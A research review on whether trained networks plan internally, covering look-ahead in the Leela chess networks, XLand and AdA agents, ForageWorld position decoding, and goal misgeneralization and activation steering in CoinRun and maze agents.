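The playing strength of each layer's readout rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until about layer 10, and then more than doubles. In the middle layers, the readouts' move ranking has almost nothing in common with the final one, although they are about as confident as the output. The network therefore reorders the moves late instead of gradually becoming more confident in an early top choice.

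In one puzzle that the network solves, the right move is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The early layers give captures the highest probability. The sacrifice ranks first at layer 6 with 27%, then falls behind a check that loses the queen. At layer 12, a quiet rook move has 52%. The sacrifice rises to 49% and then 88% only in the last two layers. A move can evidently rank first for a few layers and still be overtaken later.

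### Is look-ahead present in the failures?

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right move ranks first at some earlier layer but not in the output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, but the requirement that the full network give the right move more than 50% probability applied only to the player's later moves, after the earlier ones had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones.

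With more than a dozen readouts per puzzle, the right move will sometimes rank first by luck or because of a crude preference for captures. To find out whether look-ahead contributed, the researchers repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the right first move by more than a threshold that patching a random square exceeds only 5% of the time. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

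These results show that information about the third move is present and supports the right first move, but not that this information is why the move ranked first. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13. When they cut the single attention weight in L12H12 that connects the third move with the first, the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases. When they cut the head's other 4,095 weights together instead, it lost its lead in 9.8%. Cutting both the original weight and the corresponding weight in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that cut each head's strongest other weight.

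They treat these figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, in fewer than half of these puzzles, the tests establish that look-ahead was necessary for the lead. In the rest, look-ahead may have been one of several influences.

### Which moves the network drops

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The 87.3% is partly due to the filter, which favours sacrifices. In a set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, sacrifices occur in 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones.

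The network's value output, which predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, seems to contradict its policy's choice of move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network plays.

But getting these ratings required making each move on the board and running the network again. At the puzzle position, where the network has to choose, its value output averages only 21.6% for a win and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the predicted chance of winning rises to 75.6%. The 97.0% figure therefore shows that the network recognises a good position once it is on the board, which is easier than recognising it one move earlier.

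The low value at the puzzle position doesn't prove that the network missed the win, either. A position's value should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the network is to play each move:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

Here *V(s → m)* is the value for the same player after move *m*. On average, the network gives the right move a probability of only 16.9%, so even a move that nearly always wins can't raise the total much. The formula predicts a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the network's own estimate of 21.6%. We would expect a low value from any network that seldom plays the winning move, whatever the cause.

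Monroe and colleagues also tested their newer Leela network with and without one move of explicit search. The network solved 93.5% of a puzzle set when it chose moves by policy, in a single run. With search, it ran once for every legal move and chose the move that led to the position with the best value. This raised the share solved to 97.2%, removing more than half of the failures.

### Steering against caution

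Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play outweighs the sacrifices. They measured such preferences with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, a chess engine whose programmers had written separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. If move *m* changes a score by Δ*c*ₘ, the preference at layer *ℓ* is the average change over all moves:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m$$

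Suppose a readout gives 70% to a move that makes the king 20 points safer and 30% to one that makes it 40 points less safe. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 points. In positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference causes the failures, they calculated which change in the activations would most reduce the network's emphasis on the opponent's threats, and added it to every square at layer 13. On the 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network newly solved 519 and newly failed 129, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection.

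The 71.7% figure is inflated because the network fails every puzzle in that collection by definition, so an edit can add solutions but not lose any. The edit also does more than restore lost solutions. Among the ordinary puzzles, it solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 235, nearly half, were puzzles that no layer had solved. Aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so a more aggressive network would solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer.

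It's also hard to tell whether an edit acts through the concept it is named after. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies another chess transformer that plays without search. Editing a direction for pinned pieces changed the predicted value, but controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, complicated the interpretation. Sandmann and colleagues compared their edit with 50 random directions, which did much worse, and with edits for other chess concepts. Concepts that distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves tended to steer better, but three of the four safety concepts did better than expected from this pattern.

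The strongest evidence for their explanation comes from steering much earlier, at layer 2. This edit recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. On those puzzles, the readouts stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer. The edit seems to have worked mainly by changing how the final layer treated the right move, without producing a stronger solution beforehand.

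### An override or a weighing?

In forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the right move falls from 26.2% at layer 13 to 15.9% in the output. Often the move was only narrowly ahead before it fell behind. This looks less dramatic than an "override", a word that suggests a separate process cancels a decision the network has already reached.

The final layer also corrects many errors. The right move leads at layer 13 in only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles, so the final layer corrects the other 5,500 or so. In about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles, the right move leads at layer 13 but the final layer replaces it with a wrong one. The final layer therefore corrects more puzzles than it gets wrong, even though the puzzles were chosen for being hard to solve by simple heuristics. In ordinary play, it adds about 600 Elo points over the layer 13 readout.

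The errors are nevertheless systematic. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards that move. They think such positions probably never occurred in its training games, so the network applies a preference that works well in those games to rare positions where it fails.

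The evidence is consistent with a network that combines look-ahead with other factors and gives too much weight to safety in certain sharp positions. It doesn't establish that the network has one part that looks ahead and a separate part that overrides it. The researchers say they can't describe precisely how the network implements its preference for safety.

On either reading, we can predict a network's move from its look-ahead only if we know how strongly the look-ahead affects the output relative to other influences. Researchers have traced the channels that pass the next step of the plan to the output in the Sokoban network, but nobody has traced the corresponding final step in Leela. A wrong move is also poor evidence that look-ahead was absent, since a behavioural test would count all 8,648 forgotten puzzles as failures to calculate.

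### A missed mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to trace what counts for and against a move in BT4, a larger Leela network that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Without search, BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one and 70.7% of mates in five.

A single activation in such a network often mixes several meanings, so Lin and colleagues trained substitutes for each layer's attention heads and for the small network that follows them. Each substitute learns to reproduce the original output using 16,384 features, of which at most 30 can be active on a square. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "own pawn" or "square the opponent's rook defends". The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs, so they can miss a sizable part of what the network computes.

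For a given move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features, connect those that strongly affect one another, and call the result a reasoning pathway.

In the main example, White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. BT4 gives the mate 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to taking the knight with a pawn.

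The mate works because the bishop on d3 controls h7 and the black rook does not defend that square, and the network represents both facts. Three features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and cutting that connection lowers the mate's probability to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that the black rook defends. It is active on g7 but not on h7, and copying it to h7 lowers the mate's probability to 9.3%, as expected if the rook could recapture.

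The reason for the mistake seems to involve White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. Removing it from the board, or removing only the feature that detects it, makes the network play the mate:

| Move | Original | Without the pawn | Without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes knight on g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

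Lin and colleagues explain this as excessive caution. The pawn protects the queen on h3, so the network treats White's position as secure, as if no action were needed. Without the pawn, the queen appears unprotected and has to move. As evidence, they show that removing the pawn feature weakens a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, and that the later feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected.

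The effect of the pawn is clear, but the explanation accounts for little of it. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 when the pawn feature was removed. Copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by only 3.2 points. These small effects could be parts of a larger one spread over many features. But if the network mainly favored moves by an unprotected queen, the raw score for taking on d7, before conversion to probabilities, should also have risen, and it fell from 1.95 to −2.24.

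Finding a mate in one requires checking the opponent's replies but no further move of one's own, so this failure gives little evidence about how far the network looks ahead. As in the forgotten puzzles, the network represents what makes the right move work but rates another move slightly higher. The failure is also one chosen example of a rare error, since the network missed only about 80 of the 20,000 mates in one it was tested on (99.6% accuracy).

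### Do parallel pathways compare plans?

For many positions, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the two most probable moves. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in either:

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The pathways for two candidate moves overlapped by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features out of 100. The overlap rose to 13.7%, or about 24 shared features, when both moves started from the same square. Removing a feature also affected later features in its own pathway much more than features in the other pathway. So the network seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel.

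Leela scores each move using its start and destination squares, which encourages this separation. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features become more concentrated on these squares in the later layers, as this design requires.

Separate pathways don't require look-ahead. A network with one rule that favours captures and another that favours castling would score a capture and a castling move through different features and choose the move with the higher score, without representing what happens after either. The overlap measure doesn't test whether the features in a pathway concern later moves.

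In individual cases, some of Leela's look-ahead does help decide its move. Lin and colleagues traced the same pattern as in Jenner and colleagues' main example, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. Features for the rook's attack were active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carried information from there back to g6. This pathway covers only one line, so the two-line puzzles that Cruz tested are more direct evidence of comparison. Together, the two studies support the view that Leela draws on some look-ahead when it compares moves, but they don't show that it compares complete plans by their predicted outcomes.

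An analysis by Monroe and colleagues suggests how one forward pass could process many candidate moves at once. In their design, an attention weight combines a content score, which depends on what the two squares hold, with a geometric score, which the network generates from the whole board. They measured both scores on 30,000 positions in MAIA-3, a related network that predicts human moves. Within a position, the content scores were similar whichever square was receiving information, with an average correlation of 0.82, while the geometric scores were almost uncorrelated, at 0.005. The content score seems to identify squares that are important to the whole board, while the geometric score selects those relevant to each receiving square, so each square can run its own calculation on shared information.

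Monroe and colleagues also extracted features from two middle layers of an earlier version of MAIA-3. Many have clear meanings, such as a pinned knight or a square from which a knight could give check. The features they describe concern the current board or a single possible move, not a sequence of moves. The researchers call these results preliminary and did not edit the features to test their effects. Because MAIA-3 learned to imitate people, including their mistakes, it may also have less use for long calculations than a network trained to reproduce a search.

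## What did open-ended worlds such as XLand show?

Sokoban levels and chess positions vary, but the rules and the goal stay the same. In XLand, a family of 3D games made at the AI company DeepMind, a program generates the goals as well. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents there on millions of tasks (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). Different goals often require different behaviour, so these agents fit the assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues' argument better than the Sokoban agents do. If that argument is right, we might expect the XLand agents to plan.

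### How XLand generates its tasks

Each task combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a small landscape of tiles and ramps, with objects in three colours and four shapes. The agent sees the world in first person and can carry objects. It also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds. A world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

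A goal is a logical formula made of predicates, which are simple statements such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". It can offer several options, each a set of predicates that must all be true at once. If *φ*ᵢⱼ is 1 when predicate *j* of option *i* is true and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

$$r = \max_i \min_j \varphi_{ij}$$

The agent therefore earns one point for every step in which at least one option is fully satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no agent can score more than 900. Even three options of three predicates each allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The agent receives its own goal as input, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

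Most randomly generated tasks are poor training material because the agent either solves them already or never scores. Before training on a task, the agent therefore plays it ten times, and so does a policy that acts at random. The program accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores high but reliably beats the random policy, and the random policy scores little. With example thresholds from Stooke and colleagues, the agent would have to score below 450 points in all ten attempts and beat the random policy by more than 2 points in each.

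The thresholds change too. A population of agents trains at once, each with its own thresholds, and occasionally a better agent replaces a worse one and passes on its settings, slightly altered. As the agents improved, their mix of training tasks shifted towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and starting positions further from the goal.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations in this way. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and also played against it. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which encouraged them to explore. The last three trained on the ordinary reward. According to DeepMind's post about the work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million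 different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

### Results on new tasks

The test set paired 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks. The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of them, though one point is a low bar in an episode of 900 steps. Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining tasks and concluded that a human couldn't have scored in them either.

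A stricter measure is the agent's score on each game divided by the score of the best mixture of a set of reference agents. The final agent reached 112% on the median game and 82% on the game at the 10th percentile. A score above 100% means that it beat the reference agents, not that it played perfectly. It also averaged 585 points on 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

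The variety of tasks was not enough without task selection. In one comparison, removing the selection lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. When Stooke and colleagues removed both the selection and the exploration reward from the first stage of training, the agents learned nothing useful.

### Trial and error

In one of the designed tasks, the agent has to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping black and yellow apart. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent first pushed all three cubes together, looked at them, then rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it happened on a correct arrangement and stopped.

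In another task, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor. It froze the slab in place and walked up it.

Both solutions could come from a heuristic of changing things until the goal is satisfied or a way to reach it opens up, then no longer changing them. An agent following this rule has to recognise success, but it doesn't have to predict what any particular throw will do. Stooke and colleagues describe the experimenting as a possible fallback heuristic for when the agent can't solve a task directly. DeepMind also acknowledges that the behaviours often look accidental, although they occur consistently.

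The agent's failures are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. The agent failed when reaching the goal required several ramps in a row. When a chasm separated it from the target, it fell in and could not get out. Even a player who looked ahead would avoid the edge only if they had learned that some places have no exit, and the training worlds contained no such places. The chasm therefore tests the agent's knowledge of its world as much as its ability to look ahead.

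### What the activations contained

The XLand agent does compare alternatives, because its designers built a comparison into the network. An agent that can choose among several options should do at least as well as one restricted to a single option:

$$V^*(g) \ge \max_i V^*(g_i)$$

Here *V\** is the best achievable value, *g* the whole goal and *gᵢ* one of its options. At each step, the network estimates the reward it would collect by pursuing each option, or the whole goal, until the end of the episode. If an option's estimate is higher than the whole goal's, the network chooses its action from the internal state computed for that option.

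In one episode, the agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Its estimate for another option, placing the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead. The agent chose by predicted outcome, which is hard to establish in the Sokoban network. But it chose between goals rather than sequences of actions, and the network could have learned each estimate, a single number, from similar situations without working out any moves.

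The design also limits where the agent could store a plan. The network's only memory is its recurrent part, which receives the images and the forces on a held object but not the goal. The goal enters the network after this part, at every step. The recurrent part could still store a map of the world or infer the goal from the agent's past behavior, but it has no direct way to store a route to a particular goal.

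In 500 simple tasks, Stooke and colleagues switched the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had cleared at the switch, so remembering the old goal did not hurt its performance. This result is consistent with an agent that works out its behaviour from the current goal at each step, but also with one that plans and replans quickly.

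To study the activations directly, they recorded 30,000 episodes and trained a Kohonen network, a grid of reference points that spread out to cover the recorded activations, with neighbouring points covering similar ones. Every activation then belongs to its nearest point. For a property such as "the agent is holding an object", they checked which points mostly attracted activations from moments when the property was true. They scored how well this predicts the property by

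$$\text{BAC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

where *TP* and *FN* are the shares of correctly and wrongly classified moments when the property is true, and *TN* and *FP* are the same for moments when it is false. A method that identifies 90% of the moments with an object in hand and 70% of those without scores 80%, the level at which Stooke and colleagues counted a property as present. Guessing scores 50%.

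By this standard, the activations showed whether the episode had just begun, whether the agent was holding something, whether it was earning reward, and whether it expected high reward. They also showed whether one or several predicates still had to change before the agent could score. They did not show the state of all the predicates in the goal, including those in options the agent might not be pursuing.

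None of these properties is a future action. The number of missing predicates comes closest, but it measures how much remains to be done, not how the agent will do it. Expected reward concerns the future, but training explicitly required the network to estimate it. Training also helps explain why the agent recognises a rewarding state. The agent never receives its reward as an input, but an added training loss taught the network to predict whether the relevant predicates were true.

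Stooke and colleagues did not test whether the network represents upcoming moves or routes, so their analysis leaves that question open. Their method could also have missed such information, because it assigns each activation to a single point on the grid, which can hide differences among the activations at that point. A linear probe might recover some of the hidden information.

### AdA and hidden rules

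In the original XLand, the agent knows its goal and the world always behaves in the same way. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules that differ from task to task and that the agent may have to discover. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The game can hide a whole rule, the objects in it or the condition that triggers it.

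The agent AdA (short for Adaptive Agent) attempts each task several times in a row. The world resets after every attempt, but the agent's memory doesn't, so it can use what it learned. During training it had one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each. It stores its experience in a transformer that can attend to earlier moments. The largest version has 533 million weights.

AdA's tasks come from a pool generated in advance. One selection method keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to have the most room for improvement and trains on those. This method worked better than a filter like the one in the original XLand, and both worked much better than choosing tasks at random.

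The training algorithm, Muesli, is model-based. It trains an additional network to predict rewards, values and the agent's own action probabilities up to four steps ahead, and it uses one-step predictions to determine which actions should become more probable. Four steps last about half a second, while an attempt lasts 75 to 300 steps. Bauer and colleagues describe no search through these predictions when the agent acts. But because training includes predicting actions a few steps ahead, finding the next few actions in AdA's activations would be weak evidence that planning had arisen by itself.

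AdA improved with additional attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. In one designed task, where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, it tried combinations at first and later went directly to the right objects. With eight attempts, its final score was close to that of a version trained further on the test tasks. Across 30 designed tasks, it improved with practice at about the same rate as human players, though the humans reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

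Bauer and colleagues also tested the effect of task variety. They trained networks of the same size on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) and on one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger of the two network sizes tested benefited more. Large networks apparently overfit to smaller pools. But the larger pool had both more worlds and more games, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

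To vary complexity separately, they used two pools of equal size, one with simpler worlds. Enlarging the network could help less on the simpler pool. They tested each group of agents on tasks like those it had trained on, so this result doesn't establish which pool produces better agents.

### Adapting quickly without looking ahead

These experiments on the task pool measured scores, and a higher score after several attempts is not evidence of look-ahead. Suppose AdA needs the purple cube from the earlier example. In its first attempt it tries different pairs of objects until the cube appears, and in its second it goes straight to the right pair. It might have learned the rule and worked out which pair produces the cube, or it might equally have remembered and repeated what it did just before it was rewarded. Both explanations predict a steep improvement between the first attempt and the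 second.

A better test would teach the agent two rules in separate attempts and then set a goal that requires using both in succession. The agent couldn't just repeat a successful attempt from memory, because it would never have reached that goal before. It might still find the combination by quick experimentation, so the test would have to count its mistakes or examine its activations.

A much smaller network shows how hard it is to infer the mechanism from the behaviour. Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on small grid worlds and branching mazes in *From Memories to Maps*. In each new environment, the network received a record of another agent's exploration and had to choose the best action from a given place. In the 5 by 5 grids, it did nearly as well as possible once the record contained a single reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut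 in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

Fang and Rajan analysed the network and found that its method matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning, even though its shortcuts through places that never appeared in the record look like planning on a map. The network stores intermediate results in memory while it processes the record and retrieves them when it has to act. Those results could include information about future moves, so the finding does not rule out every form of look-ahead. It also provides little direct evidence about AdA, because this network learned from examples of optimal actions instead of from reward.

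### Future positions in ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct search for information about the future in a large open world. Its environment, ForageWorld, generates a new 96-by-96-square world for every episode. The agent sees only a 9-by-11-square window around itself. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Its reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half of their maximum.

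The main agent has a recurrent layer of 512 units and about 6.5 million weights. It trained for three billion steps with PPO, a common model-free algorithm. After training, it explores a new world in widening loops and then returns to places where it found food. An agent without recurrence gets stuck in small loops and dies much sooner, so the behaviour depends on memory.

The training also included a second task. At every step, the network had to report its position relative to where it had started, and training reduced the error

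$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right]$$

where *pₜ* is the true position and *p̂ₜ* the reported one. The agent is model-free, but reward was not its only training signal.

To look for plans, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders on the recurrent activations *hₜ*. For each interval Δ*t*, a separate decoder predicts where the agent will be, or was, that many steps away:

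$$\hat{Y}_{t+\Delta t} = A h_t + b$$

The decoders were trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the rest. They beat the baseline for intervals of up to 50 to 100 steps into both the past and the future, but only for positions relative to the starting point. They did no better than chance on positions relative to the agent's own body.

A horizon of 50 to 100 steps may not show long-term planning, because the baseline is weak. It is based on the agent's average displacement, which is roughly the error of assuming that the agent stays where it is. A decoder that knows only the agent's current position can do better, because the world has edges and the agent often returns to its starting point. For example, an agent far to the east will probably be further west later.

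A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the agent's east–west positions are centred on the start and equally spread out at all times, and let *ρ* be the correlation between positions Δ*t* steps apart. The squared error of the best linear prediction from the present position, divided by that of assuming no movement, is

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{2(1-\rho)} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.75, so the typical error is about 13% smaller, even though the decoder has no information about the agent's intentions. A stronger baseline would have predicted the future from the agent's true position and recent movements. If predictions from the activations were still more accurate, the activations would have to contain something more, such as a destination.

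The added loss makes this concern more serious. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without it, decoding fell to chance for both past and future positions. The loss concerns only the present position, so it does not teach the network to predict the future. But future positions could be decoded only from networks trained to output the agent's present position, as we would expect if the decoders mostly extrapolated from that position.

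Some evidence suggests that the decoders relied on more than the present position. The decoders for past and future positions gave weight to overlapping sets of units, and the sets diverged at longer intervals. If both decoders had relied only on the present position, they should have used much the same units. But decoder weights don't reliably show what a unit represents when many units are correlated.

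The agents without the added loss also moved much like the others. They performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones, so keeping track of position seems to help when distances are long. Since these agents still followed the general pattern of exploring and returning without decodable future positions, the decoded information probably does not produce that pattern.

### Choosing a patch 50 steps ahead

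Simmons-Edler and colleagues also used a logistic regression to predict which patch of food the agent would return to. They went back 50 steps from each meal and based the prediction on the agent's history with the available patches. Across five agents and 7,978 observations, the agents tended to choose patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows, and to avoid patches where they had met predators.

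These preferences are statistically clear, but they explain only a small part of the choices. From the reported fit, the regression typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The experimenters also chose the 50-step interval. They described the patches as they were 50 steps before each meal, which does not show that the agent had already settled on a destination. An agent that drifted towards areas with many cows and decided only when it saw one would produce similar preferences. The analysis does not use the agent's activations.

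Bush and colleagues intervened on their Sokoban agent's activations, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no such edits in ForageWorld. Their linear decoders would allow them to shift the recurrent activations until the decoder predicts that the agent will be to the north in 50 steps, then see whether it goes there. Without such a test, the results show that future positions can be decoded, perhaps largely because they follow from the present position, but not that the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

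### A smaller XLand for testing plans

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have looked for representations of future actions inside XLand or AdA agents. These worlds are far more varied than Sokoban, but there is far less evidence about what happens inside the agents trained in them.

One obstacle is that the correct plan in a 3D world is hard to determine. XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified version of XLand on a flat grid, makes this much easier. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each task as having a hidden goal and hidden rules that turn one kind of tile into another, and several rules may have to be applied in a fixed order. The simulator contains the goal and the rules, so a program can compute the exact sequence of subgoals for every task.

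That work uses the sequences in an extra training task, so finding them inside the trained network would be unsurprising. An agent trained on reward alone would give a cleaner test. Researchers could probe its activations for the next subgoal and the one after that, then edit the representation of the later one and see whether the agent prepares for the edited subgoal. The hidden rules would help, because the agent can't know the sequence at the start of a task. If it plans, later subgoals should become readable from its activations only after it has seen enough to work them out.

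## What did agents learn in mazes, CoinRun and MiniPacman?

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin without touching monsters or lava. The game belongs to Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun and a Procgen maze game to study which goal an agent learns when the levels vary but the reward stays in the same place. They looked mainly at the agents' behaviour, and also at the network's estimates of future reward, but did not ask whether the agents plan.

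### A coin that never moves

Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with PPO, the same model-free algorithm as in ForageWorld. The network was feedforward and received one frame at a time, so any planning would have to happen within a single forward pass, as in Leela.

In training, the coin always lay against a wall at the right end of the level and was the only source of reward. In the test levels, it lay in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal, much like the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example.

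The agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that can't see the coin and only runs into it by accident.

The agent learned to cope with unfamiliar levels by training on 100,000 layouts, but no layout showed whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent pursue them anywhere. Another follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that kept learning on the test levels without reward and also came to pursue the coin.

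### Hints about planning

In one experiment relevant to planning, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall.

If the agent had predicted where its moves would lead and chosen the positions its critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing it. The result is therefore evidence against planning guided by the critic's estimates. The agent could still have been planning towards another goal, such as getting as far right as possible, but a simple rule of moving right and avoiding obstacles would explain the same behaviour.

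In another game, the agent collects keys and earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, including those it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. No route leads to those pictures, so in these episodes the agent was apparently not checking whether it could reach its target. But this happened only occasionally, and an agent that planned routes but misread the screen might do the same.

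The maze experiments provide less evidence about planning. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied the choice between colour and shape in smaller mazes without dead ends, where even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects in time. Such mazes make it easy to measure preferences but can't show whether an agent works out a route.

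### Goal-directed behaviour without a known method

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether a path is goal-directed. It compares two explanations of a path *τ*:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first number is the path's average probability if the agent is pursuing one of many possible goals *R*. The second is the path's average probability under many fixed rules *d*, each of which picks a move based on what lies directly ahead. The weights *η* give the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. A path counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger.

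In a test on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999 for a path that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. It was 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route.

The test separates competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence, but its result doesn't depend on how an agent finds its path. A table that lists the right direction for every square would produce the same efficient path as a planner and get the same score. Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. More recent work on these games still focuses on goals. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses versions of the corner maze and the game with keys and chests to study a training objective intended to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal.

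### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network of one of the maze agents from Langosco and colleagues. In the agent's training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, 32,768 in total.

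The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that track the position of the cheese. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

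Mini and colleagues could also often steer the agent to a part of the maze by setting a single corresponding activation in one channel to a high value. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-move figures; if every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow a 20-step path exactly in about one attempt in 6,000. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

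These edits give causal evidence that the agent represents its goal, but not that it represents a route there. In a further experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the change that the cheese produces in the agent's activations, and the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were absent. Subtracting the change recorded in one maze had the same effect in another maze with different walls, as long as the cheese was in nearly the same place. The change therefore seems to encode where the cheese is and little about how to get there.

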